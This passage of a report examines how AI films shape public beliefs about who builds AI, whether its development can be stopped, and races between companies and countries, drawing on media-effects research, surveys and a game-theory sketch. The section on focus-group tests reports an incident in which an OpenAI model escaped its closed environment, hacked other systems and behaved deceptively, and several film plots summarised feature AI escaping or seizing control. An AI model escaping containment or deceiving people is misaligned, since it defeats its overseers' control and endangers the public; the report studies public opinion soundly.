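| Creator portrayed as a child prodigy | 14 of 116 creators | 12% |
| AI made by a corporation | 32 of 86 films | 37% |
| AI made by a corporation, with no scientist in charge | 10 of 86 films | 12% |
| AI made by a military organization | 10 of 86 films | 12% |
| AI with no identifiable creator | 56 of 142 films | 39% |

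Cave and colleagues' main example of a genius is Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man* (2008), who designed a circuit board at four and an engine at six. In a later film he solves time travel in one night. A genius can also run a company, as both Stark and Nathan in *Ex Machina* do, so this category overlaps with the one Cave and colleagues call the "corporate creator".

A company makes the AI in more than a third of the films where the AI has an identifiable creator, and almost a third of those company films have no individual scientist in charge. This makes it less clear that AI films teach people to believe in a lone inventor.

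Even so, in most of the 86 films, very few people seem to have created the AI. If the researchers counted a returning character such as Stark once for each film, at most 30 films had more than one creator (116 − 86 = 30), so at least 56 had exactly one. Ten of the 116 creators were companies, which leaves at least 46 films, or 53 per cent, with a single individual. Some of those individuals may have had a busy laboratory around them, so this figure does not measure how many worked alone.

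The films with no identifiable creator may matter just as much. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mentioned "invisible programmers" as a feature of popular AI stories. Such a film may leave viewers with no idea of who builds AI, rather than the belief that one man does. The films differ too much on this point for cultivation theory to predict a single effect. The count also gives every film equal weight, though far more people have seen *Avengers: Infinity War* than most of the others.

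The novelist L. R. Lam agrees that fiction often shows one inventor, and says in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that "in reality science is so much more collaborative than that." But people imagined solitary scientists long before there were AI films. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in films, links the image of the mad scientist to the impression that scientists work alone in isolated laboratories, and traces that image to medieval portrayals of alchemists. If a survey found that many people imagine a lone AI inventor, they might have got the idea from *Frankenstein* or a cartoon.

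### *Ex Machina* and *Transcendence*

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan makes every decision about Ava, including whether to build her, who may meet her and when to replace her. Cave and colleagues argue that his wealth and genius place him outside the constraints of society, and that he can abuse both his robots and Caleb because his house is accessible only by helicopter. Caleb is the only person in a position to object, and he signs a non-disclosure agreement before Nathan shows him anything. He eventually reprograms the doors in secret, and Ava escapes.

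A viewer of *Ex Machina* could easily infer that the safety of AI depends on one man's character, because Nathan's isolation is visible in almost every scene and the evidence against this takes up only a few lines of dialogue. Nathan developed Ava with data from his search engine and with voices and faces from the world's phones, whose cameras and microphones he had secretly switched on. He tells Caleb that the phone manufacturers knew, but couldn't accuse him without admitting that they were doing it too. So Nathan needed a huge company and the silence of several manufacturers, any of which could have exposed him.

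*Transcendence* (2014) begins with a community of researchers and narrows to a married couple. Anti-AI extremists fatally wound Will Caster, a famous AI researcher. His wife Evelyn, also an AI researcher, uploads his mind to a computer. Their friend Max helps, then decides that the machine isn't Will and wants to shut it down. Evelyn throws him out and connects the machine to the internet. It grows for two years before government agents and the extremists join forces to attack it. Evelyn sacrifices herself to shut it down.

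More people object in *Transcendence* than in *Ex Machina*, but no employer, funder or regulator has to approve the upload. Evelyn makes the most important decisions because she loves her husband and can't accept his death. A viewer might conclude that whoever has direct access to an AI controls it.

The film also gives Will most of the credit for work that two people did. Cave and colleagues describe a scene in which a fan asks for "Dr Caster's" autograph and means only Will, although Evelyn has the same title and is standing beside him. She later takes apart their AI system and reuses it, which requires her to know his work well. Viewers can therefore remember the work as that of one genius, even though the film shows a collaboration.

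### Whom people blame after a story about one person

In Shanto Iyengar's experiments, television news about particular people led viewers to blame individuals for social problems. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), Iyengar had people in Suffolk County, New York, fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. Iyengar distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for relieving it. On all four issues, people's views about responsibility helped predict their other opinions, even after adjusting for party, ideology, knowledge and social status.

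A viewer of Ex Machina may blame Nathan for creating a dangerous machine and still think the government should deal with such machines. A researcher who asked only who was to blame would miss the second belief.

According to Springer and Harwood (2023), people who saw general coverage of crime, poverty and unemployment tended to blame failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy, while those who saw reports about particular poor people were more inclined to blame the poor. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), Iyengar described the same tendency for terrorism and argued that it hides how political leaders contribute to problems.

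The poverty result doesn't apply well to AI films, because the people in those reports were suffering from the problem, whereas Nathan causes it. Viewers can reasonably blame him for Ava, as they couldn't blame an unemployed man for a recession. The terrorism result is a closer match, since the individuals in those reports had done the harm. If that result applies to AI, viewers may correctly blame the inventor without asking who should have supervised him.

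A story about one person can also raise support for public action. Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett (2020), in *There's More to the Story*, gave a national sample of American adults stories about childhood obesity. One version followed a mother caring for her daughter, and another followed a whole neighbourhood. Both explained how surroundings shape what people eat and argued for policy changes, and both increased support for community-level policies compared with no message. The paper also cites two experiments in which messages about an individual child reduced support for such policies, partly because people blamed the child.

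Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, linked the content of Dutch news about the 2009–2015 economic crisis to survey answers from 3,270 people. News about individual cases made people less likely to blame individual citizens, the opposite of what Iyengar's poverty experiments would predict. It also made them hold politicians less responsible, while general coverage made them hold politicians more responsible. Both effects on political blame occurred mainly among people with right-wing economic views. A film about one founder might likewise make some viewers less likely to hold governments responsible for AI, particularly those who already prefer a smaller state.

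All of this concerns news or campaign messages, but *How anecdotal accounts in news and in fiction can influence judgments* (Strange and Leung, 1999) tested fiction as well. The 95 participants read either no story or one about a teenager planning to drop out of high school. In one version his trouble came mostly from his inner-city school, and in the other from his own emotions and lack of motivation. The story influenced what people saw as the causes of the national dropout problem and how they thought the country should solve it, whether they read it as news or as fiction.

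Readers drew different conclusions because the two versions emphasized different causes. The number of characters can't explain the difference, since both versions were about the same kind of boy. If *Ex Machina* had shown Nathan's directors learning about Ava and deciding not to ask questions, it would still be a film about Nathan, but more viewers might blame poor oversight.

This is the best reason to apply the news research to films, but it comes from one small experiment. If about 38 people read the story as news and 38 as fiction, the researchers would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.64 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/38)), so fiction could have had a noticeably weaker effect than news.

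### Technology executives as villains

Many recent films give audiences a technology executive to blame. The historian Joe Street says in Marketplace's *Hollywood brings Big Tech's drama to the big screen* (2026) that films about these executives went from "young and quirky" in the 2010s to "dark and consequential". The historian Margaret O'Mara told the article's reporter, Pandey, that the public's "ardent love affair" with technology had ended. Pandey thinks Hollywood is reflecting this disillusionment, so the films may result from public distrust more than they cause it.

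The change began before 2026. *Prometheus by the Bay* (Hunter and Street, 2023) examines three films with Silicon Valley villains: *Terminator Genisys* (2015), *Ant-Man* (2015) and *Venom* (2018). Each took more than $440 million at the box office. The paper contrasts the villains, who run companies for profit, with Victor Frankenstein, who worked alone in pursuit of knowledge. In *Ant-Man*, the inventor Hank Pym cannot stop his successor from turning his technology into a weapon because he has lost control of the company in a boardroom coup.

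Hunter and Street see these films as criticism of a whole economic system. Viewers may not, since they can easily dismiss a man who sells weapons to a secret criminal organization as evil. One way to tell which lesson a film supports is to ask whether the disaster would still have happened with a decent person in charge. The disaster in *Ex Machina* might not have happened. On Hunter and Street's reading of *Terminator Genisys*, it probably would have, because the company builds its AI to dominate personal computing and any rival executive would have the same motive. This is a way to interpret films, and nobody has tested whether audiences think like this.

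*The Social Reckoning* (2026), a film about Facebook, deals more with accountability. According to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains* (2026), the film's heroes are a journalist and a whistleblower who warned the company that its platform was harming users. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, refuses to act and says the company isn't in the business of censorship. Viewers see employees who understand the problem but lack the power to fix it, and a press that can at least expose it. The same story would work for an AI company.

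Critics disagree about the message of *Artificial*, the drama about OpenAI. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) describes the film's Sam Altman as "a manipulative Bond villain". Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, writes that the film "doesn't come across as an indictment of the forces producing" AI. He thinks it makes a strong case that personality, ego and conflicting aims shape the technology, and he came away wondering whether anyone would want the planet's future in Altman's hands.

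*Artificial* is about a group of people rather than a lone inventor. It starts in 2003 in the Toronto laboratory of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, where the 17-year-old Ilya Sutskever impresses him. Altman recruits Sutskever more than a decade later, and a large young staff joins them. The story builds to 2023, when OpenAI's board tries to remove Altman and fails. From the same scenes, some viewers might conclude that the company needs a more honest leader, while others might conclude that a board is too weak to control such a company and that governments need to set rules.

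The film comes during a wider argument about AI companies. A month before the premiere, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cheshire reports that the warning prompted worldwide discussion.

### Who builds AI and who decides

The leading AI models of 2026 come from large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which rely on many researchers and engineers, as well as chip makers, data centres and investors. Nathan's house is therefore a misleading picture of how people build advanced AI. But control isn't necessarily spread evenly among everyone involved. Coxon could leave Anthropic and criticize it, but could not stop a project just by resigning.

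The real dispute at OpenAI shows why how many people build AI is a separate question from how many make decisions about it. The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman and did so, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman was very powerful, but his power depended on the support of employees and an investor. A viewer of *Artificial* would be right to conclude that one executive can have great influence over AI, but wrong to conclude that he builds it himself.

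Opinion polls would need to ask separately about who people think builds AI and who they think controls it. For the first, a pollster could ask roughly how many people worked on the latest version of ChatGPT. For the second, the pollster could ask who could have prevented its release, and offer the chief executive, the board, the staff, the government and nobody as answers.

Asking people whether they trust AI executives would not show how much control they think those executives have. One person may distrust Altman because she thinks he can do whatever he likes, and another because she thinks he must do whatever investors demand. Asking whom they blame can be equally uninformative. Most of the Norwich cinema audience blamed "everybody" for climate change, which leaves unclear who they thought had the power to act.

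## Beliefs about whether AI development can be stopped

In *Artificial*, a board fails to remove the head of one company, which leaves open whether anyone could halt the technology itself. "Stopping AI" can mean switching off one machine, destroying one project, or halting development everywhere by law or agreement. Success at one is little evidence that the others are possible. When the astronaut in *2001* disconnects HAL, an identical computer and the organization that uses it are still operating on Earth.

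Films tend to merge the three because a climax needs something the hero can reach and break. Viewers may therefore come away with a strong opinion about whether AI can be stopped without having considered which of the three they mean.

### *Terminator 2* and *Terminator 3*

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Sarah Connor knows that the AI Skynet will start a nuclear war in 1997. She learns that Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne, is designing the processor that will make Skynet possible. She sets out to kill him but can't go through with it. When he hears what his work will lead to, he helps her, her son John and a reprogrammed Terminator blow up his laboratory. Sarah and John then melt down the remaining technology from the future, including the Terminator, because somebody could copy the chip in its head.

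This plan makes sense only if no other team can do the same work. The film makes that believable because Dyson got his ideas from studying a broken chip from the first film's Terminator, and he would never have had them on his own. Without the chip, his rivals are presumably decades behind.

The AI project in *Terminator 2* depends on a chip from the future, but real AI companies have no equivalent. Several of them have comparable models, researchers have published many of the methods, and the staff of a destroyed laboratory could join a competitor. A viewer who judged real companies by the film would overestimate what closing one project could achieve.

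*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) reverses the previous film's lesson that people can prevent the war. The war did not come in 1997, but another Terminator tells John that he only postponed it and that it is inevitable. The US Air Force has continued the work on Skynet, which has spread as software through ordinary computers all over the world, so there is no central machine to destroy. John reaches a mountain base where he expects to destroy Skynet, but he finds an old fallout shelter, and the missiles launch.

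Destroying one laboratory would probably not be enough to stop AI development, as *Terminator 3* suggests. But other measures might work, and nobody in *Terminator 2* or *Terminator 3* tries to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. Even the war that *Terminator 3* presents as inevitable depends on a choice. A computer virus is disabling the military's networks, and the general in charge of Skynet reluctantly gives it control of them under pressure from his superiors. A viewer could reasonably conclude that he should have refused.

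| Film | Switching off one machine | Destroying one project | Halting development by law or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | Works | Nobody tries | Nobody tries |
| *Terminator 2* | Works | Works | Nobody tries |
| *Terminator 3* | Works on a robot, fails on Skynet | Only delays the war | Nobody tries |
| *Ex Machina* | Fails | Nobody tries | Nobody tries |

*Terminator 3* also presents delay as failure, although blowing up the laboratory gave billions of people about seven more years. A pause in AI development would also be a delay, and its value would depend on how people used the time. John spent those years in hiding, whereas supporters of a pause generally want time to make AI safer or to agree on rules.

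An experiment with the two films would need a separate question about each way of stopping AI development. *Terminator 2* might convince people that sabotage works, and *Terminator 3* that it doesn't, without changing what either audience thinks about treaties.

### The lessons missing from the screen

Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about technology in science fiction, tried to find out which lessons about AI are missing from films. He began with a list that eight people made at a workshop. For *Untold AI* (2018), a series of blog posts, he used Wikipedia and IMDb to extend the list to 119 films, television series and single episodes.

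For each title, Noessel asked what it implied people should do about AI now. This gave him 35 lessons, which *Untold AI* ranks by how often they appear. The three most common, in order, are that AI will be a useful servant, that evil people will use it for evil, and that AI will try to subjugate humanity. None of the 35 is about whether people can stop AI development. The closest is that AI will evolve too quickly for humans to manage its growth.

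Noessel then read manifestos on AI from research and policy groups, merged their recommendations into one list, and compared it with the lessons from the screen. His *Untold AI* video (2020) and the posts published with it give the results. He found 22 of the recommendations on screen and 27 missing. The number missing rose to 29 in July 2018, after he added Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped write. He sorted the recommendations into five groups.

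| Group | A recommendation seen on screen | A recommendation missing from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Build the right AI | People must be able to correct or unplug it | People must be able to ask a human to review its decisions |
| Build it in the right way | Study human reactions to AI | Encourage researchers to cooperate |
| Manage the risks | Ban autonomous weapons | Create law on who is liable for harm |
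| Monitor AI | Watch for malicious AI | Find measures that show when AI is becoming dangerous |
| Tell accurate stories about it | None | Improve legislators' understanding of AI |

Films and television often show people unplugging a machine, but they rarely show the measurements needed to decide when to unplug it, or legislators who understand what they are regulating. A lasting halt would need both the measurements and the informed legislators. Noessel thinks these seldom appear mostly because such work makes dull viewing. Designing a machine is slow and repetitive, and a story about monitoring one must explain the machine and then the monitor.

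None of the 49 manifesto recommendations in the original comparison is to pause or stop AI development in general, so the comparison does not show that films neglect this option. One recommendation is to encourage innovation. Prominent calls for a pause came later, in 2023. In one of the plots Noessel suggests to writers, a politician vilifies all forms of AI and destroys public funding for it, which lets secret corporate and military projects flourish and eventually take over. Viewers of that film might conclude that restricting AI makes things worse.

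Noessel did the coding himself and calls it "much more of a craft than a science". A coder interested in beliefs about control would probably have added the lesson from *Terminator 3* that disaster is inevitable. Noessel also gave every title equal weight, although audiences have spent far longer with the android Data in *Star Trek* than with most film villains. Like any content analysis, his list can't show what viewers inferred.

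### Fear works better with a remedy

Researchers on health campaigns have for decades studied *fear appeals*, messages that try to frighten people into doing something, such as giving up smoking. Many theories predict that a fear appeal will work only if people also believe that the recommended action works (*response efficacy*) and that they can carry it out (*self-efficacy*). Someone who thinks AI development is unstoppable has low response efficacy for any campaign to stop it, even if taking part is as easy as signing a petition.

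*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average effect size of 0.29 compared with a milder message or none. The average was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about either kind of efficacy and 0.21 for those that did not, so frightening messages still worked without such a statement, but about half as well. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

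A message's effect depends on whether it supports self-efficacy (the belief that one can take an action) or response efficacy (the belief that the action will work). *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, looking only at intentions and behaviour.

| What the frightening message included | Effect size | 95 per cent confidence interval |
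|---|---|---|
| A statement that the remedy works | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Nothing about whether the remedy works | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| Doubts about whether the remedy works | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Encouragement that people can carry it out | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| Nothing about whether people can carry it out | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.34 |

Only the statement that the remedy works made a reliable difference. If the same is true of AI, campaigners would gain more by showing that a treaty could work than by telling people that writing to a politician is easy.

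Most of this evidence comes from comparing different studies, so the messages that described a working remedy may have been better in other ways too. Only 15 of the 84 papers deliberately varied the efficacy information along with the level of fear, and only one of those varied the two kinds of efficacy separately.

Researchers also disagree about what happens when people have no faith in the remedy. *Reactions to threatening health messages* describes an earlier meta-analysis in which threats worked only when efficacy was high. When it was low, threats seemed to make behaviour worse, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. That analysis is weaker evidence than the two larger reviews because it was much smaller. Its overall estimate for behaviour came from eight studies, according to Bigsby and Albarracín. But it was stricter because it counted only what people did,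 whereas the larger reviews also counted what people said they intended to do.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages influenced attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version made no difference.

### Films that end in victory, delay or doom

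The remedy in *Terminator 2* is breaking into a company and blowing up a laboratory, so the film probably isn't the kind of frightening message that works best, even though it ends in victory. At most, it might make viewers more tolerant of sabotage, as *The Hunger Games* made people somewhat more accepting of damage to property. It gives them no reason to think that a law would work. The victory may also reassure people that somebody else will deal with the problem, a possibility that the research on fear appeals doesn't address.

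At the end of the first *Terminator* film, Sarah crushes the machine that was sent to kill her, then drives off to prepare for a war she still expects. She plans to survive and raise a son who can fight. A viewer persuaded by the film might, like the survivalists in Fiske's review, store food and never think of contacting a politician.

*Terminator 3*, which ends in doom, is like a health message that says the remedy doesn't work. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, such messages did no worse than messages that didn't mention the remedy, so there is little basis for predicting that the film would make viewers less willing to act. But the film could be more discouraging than a health message because it suggests that every remedy will fail, while a health message usually casts doubt on only one and leaves people free to think of others.

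If half of a comparison group were willing to support a campaign, an effect size of 0.18 would raise this to about 57 per cent, and 0.35 to about 64 per cent, using the bell-curve method described earlier. A film that showed a believable remedy would therefore win over about 7 more people in every 100 than one that didn't.

Even that is probably optimistic for AI, because about 80 per cent of the comparisons in the analysis were about health, where people can often protect themselves. For messages about the environment and society, which are closer to AI policy, the average effect was only 0.06, enough to raise support from 50 to about 52 per cent. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger average of 0.24 for this category, but the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. Both estimates are based on fewer than 15 comparisons.

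Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, so film-makers who want viewers to act might gain nothing from a more horrifying apocalypse. Messages had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended an ongoing one (0.21). Getting viewers to sign a petition after a film is therefore a more realistic goal than getting them to join a campaign that will last for years.

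### What people want governments to do

Many people want governments to regulate AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The average respondent in every country agreed that AI requires regulation, with the strongest agreement in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

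The survey included an experiment on what kind of regulation people preferred. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

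People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Overall, people also preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

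Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about a pause or whether anyone could stop AI development. A 2023 survey of Americans came closer, with questions about slowing AI development and banning some kinds of advanced AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to support both measures if they saw AI as risky or trusted the government, and less likely if they trusted AI companies.

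The link with trust in government may reflect a belief about control, since people who think the government is incompetent have little reason to expect a ban to work. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship between trust in government and support for regulation. People may favour "regulation" in general without thinking about who would enforce it, but consider the enforcer when asked about a ban. This is only a guess, since the surveys also covered different countries and years.

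Because support for regulation is already high, a film has less room to increase it. The same was true of support for a nuclear freeze before *The Day After* aired. A film could more easily change whether people believe regulation would work.

### A real incident persuades where predictions did not

The message-testing firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in late July 2026 and again in August. Participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes both rounds.

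The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced those warnings with a recent event, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

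After hearing about the incident, participants brought up *2001*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The August script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so it may have prompted these references. But participants had presumably known some of these films for years, and many had still found the danger implausible in July. The real event made the danger believable, and the films then gave people a familiar way to talk about it.

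The summary omits who paid for the tests and how many people took part. It calls the script in favour of AI development the "opposition" script, which suggests that the work was meant to help campaigners for regulation. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Since the firm did not randomly assign people to one script or the other, it can't show how much of the difference was due to the incident.

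In July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government safety tests, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, but none would halt AI development. The kill switch is the remedy most familiar from films, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut disconnects the computer HAL.

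Doubting that the rules would work is different from doubting the danger. Some liberals supported specific rules but feared that companies would ignore them or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked who would regulate the regulators, a question that a more vivid portrayal of the danger would not answer.

### Does fiction drive calls for a pause?

Some critics of AI regulation say that films have made the public and politicians irrationally afraid. Before the 2016 Academy Awards, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned in *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies* that a fixation on doomsday films could lead to policies that slow innovation. Noessel fears that inaccurate stories could make people either complacent or so frightened that they fight "to prevent any development at all".

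The argument has a reasonable starting point, since films can influence beliefs about AI while providing almost no evidence for them. A pause based on such beliefs could delay useful technology for no good reason. Critics add that governments might find a pause hard to end, because people tend to prefer the status quo. That preference could equally protect companies' continued development of AI, which is the status quo now.

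The critics lack evidence that films have had this effect. ITIF's example is a senator who mentioned *Armageddon*, a film about an asteroid, at a 2013 hearing on threats from space. An expert witness explained that the film did not show how the United States should respond to an asteroid, which is what should happen at a hearing. ITIF also argued that AI was nowhere near as sophisticated as the machines in films. That was a fair point in 2016, but is much less persuasive now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own.

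Surveys give the critics little support. In the 2020 survey by Brewer and colleagues, people who watched more science fiction were not clearly less supportive of AI on a scale that included a question about banning it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to favour regulation. One would expect the opposite if support for regulation came mainly from confusing films with reality. Participants in the Engagious tests supported regulation even when they found catastrophe implausible, and they were also concerned about jobs, privacy and harm to children.

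This evidence does not rule out an effect of films. Most of it is about regulation in general, and fiction could have more influence on support for a complete halt.

Fiction could just as easily reduce support for a pause. The most common lesson in *Untold AI* is that AI will be a useful servant, and *Terminator 3* gives viewers a reason to think a pause would be pointless. Someone who opposes a pause because "you can't stop progress" may have got the idea from Nathan in *Ex Machina*. Critics who object to fiction's influence on policy should also object when it reduces support for a pause.

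Showing where a belief came from does not settle whether it is correct. A person who first worried about AI because of Skynet may since have read about real incidents and safety tests, and may now have good reasons for wanting a pause. Whether a pause is wise depends on how dangerous the next AI systems are likely to be, what people would do with the extra time, and whether companies and governments would comply.

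## Beliefs about rivalry between companies and countries

Whether companies and governments would comply with a pause depends partly on what they expect their rivals to do. The third control belief, that rivals are bound to race, is about those expectations. It can be true even if nobody wants a race.

### How rivals can race when neither wants to

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI fast or slowly, with slow development leaving time for safety work. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is, with A's score first.

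| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both go slowly, but a country that slows down alone does worst. If A's leaders think B will go slowly with probability *p*, they expect a score of 4p from going slowly and 3p + 2(1 − p) from going fast. Going slowly is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each government thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to go slowly, both will go fast, and each will then see the other's speed as proof that it was right to do so.

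Now suppose that inspectors visit both countries. If one country cheats, they catch it with probability *q*, early enough for the other to speed up too, so that both score 2. Going slowly is then better if:

p > 2(1 − q) ÷ (3 − q)

If the inspectors catch nine in ten cheats, A's leaders need only about 10 per cent confidence in B, instead of 67 per cent. They don't have to like or trust B more than before, because B would now gain less by cheating and A would lose less.

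The problem is harder if winning alone is worth more than a shared slowdown. Suppose winning alone scores 5 points instead of 3, while a shared slowdown still scores 4. A then does better by going fast whatever B does, so trusting B doesn't help. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections can still help. If inspectors catch cheating with probability q, cheating on a partner who goes slowly scores 5(1 − q) + 2q on average, which is less than 4 if q is more than a third.

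The table shows that "rivals must race" combines separate beliefs about what rivals want, what they will do and whether anyone can check, although real races have more than two competitors and nobody knows the true scores. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports a pause only if it is verifiable and includes China, and that he warns against the United States delaying alone. A person with this view thinks countries can avoid a race, but only with inspections or something similar. A film could weaken that belief by showing a rival easily fooling inspectors, without changing what viewers think the rival wants.

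### Rival states and companies on screen

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer that nobody can switch off. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two machines demand a link, develop a shared language and exchange information faster than their makers can follow. The American and Soviet leaders agree to cut the link, but have to restore it when the machines launch missiles. Both governments then secretly try to disarm their missiles. Colossus finds out, detonates warheads in their silos and announces that it will rule the world.

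Both countries have finished building their machines when the story begins, so viewers never see a leader decide whether to slow down. They do see the rival leaders talk and act together. The leaders fail because the machines are already too powerful, not because either side cheats. A viewer might conclude that enemies can work together against AI but have to start before they build it. Another might remember only that each superpower built the same dangerous machine.

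*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the sequel to the film Biden watched at Camp David. The Entity, the rogue AI from that film, is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one by one. Governments have competed to capture it for the enormous power it would give them, but the hero, Ethan Hunt, wants to destroy it. The American president's advisers urge her to attack the other nuclear powers before the Entity gets their missiles. She takes America's missiles offline instead, and Hunt's team traps the Entity in a storage device.

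The governments are competing to take the Entity, which already exists, whereas in a race each side chooses how fast to build. The fear is similar, because a government that holds back may see a rival take the Entity. The president accepts that risk without knowing what the other governments will do, and her gamble succeeds because Hunt succeeds. A viewer could admire her restraint without learning how governments might arrange such restraint when they have no hero to rely on.

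Some recent films are about rival companies. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), two firms search for a code that would let AI-controlled creations survive in the real world for more than 29 minutes. One chief executive wants to use it for food and medicine, and the other wants to use it to sell soldiers. The plot gives viewers a reason to want the better company to win, which is also an argument for racing to develop AI. In *Mountainhead* (2025), fake videos made with a billionaire's AI tools cause violence around the world. A rival has technology that could identify the fakes but won't sell it to him, and the billionaire and two friends plot to kill the rival. Advertising for *Artificial*, the drama about OpenAI, uses the phrase "arms race".

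Films picked because they feature rivals can't show how common rivalry is in AI films, and no published content analysis appears to have counted it. The shares of films in which companies or militaries build the AI don't measure it either, because a fictional company can build an AI without having a competitor. A useful count would record whether a rival exists, whether anyone takes risks because of the rival, and whether anyone proposes an agreement. *Colossus* would meet the first and third criteria, and *Tron: Ares* the first two.

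### When a weapon seems necessary

The experiments closest to this question used short texts rather than films. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked Americans about autonomous weapons after giving some of them a scenario. In some scenarios the weapons would protect American troops, and in others they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz later said that people's moral qualms also disappear when adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons.

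Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Horowitz wrote that it was too early to say that public opposition showed the weapons violated the clause. Charli Carpenter, whose earlier survey had found widespread opposition to the weapons, objected to his conclusion. She argued that his scenarios gave people reasons to want the weapons but none to fear them, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. In her view, Horowitz had invited people to set their consciences aside, so he could not measure public conscience. She added that among people who got no scenario, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them.

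Horowitz replied that he was testing whether context changes opinions and had not claimed to measure the public conscience. In a longer version of the reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016), he explained that he had left out scenarios in which the weapons were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he expected such scenarios to increase opposition. He also argued that people rarely form opinions about foreign policy in isolation, since politicians and campaigners are always giving them reasons.

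Horowitz's experiment shows that opinions can change, but Carpenter is right that it shows little about what people think is moral. Her objection also applies to research on AI films. An experimenter who showed people only a ruthless rival would probably find more support for racing, but would not know whether a rival who kept a promise would have the opposite effect. *Colossus* and *Tron: Ares* would make a better pair than two films with similar villains. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, so the size of the change may not apply to the whole country.

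### Different accounts of a US–China race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested accounts of an AI race directly. They told all their American participants that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned people to read nothing more or one of three short news articles:

- an official's argument that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
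- a warning from Elon Musk that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- the same warning with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people

Participants rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

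Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The other two articles had little effect, and none of the three clearly changed support for cooperation. Oddly, Hawking's warning didn't have the same effect as Musk's, though both described the same danger. The difference could be chance, or the appeal to common humanity may have distracted people from the war.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their two answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Many seem to have wanted their country to arm and negotiate at the same time. These aims can be consistent, because a government may want something to bargain with. But a rival who sees only the investment may conclude that the offer to cooperate is a trick. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that messages about the danger of a race need to explain this trade-off.

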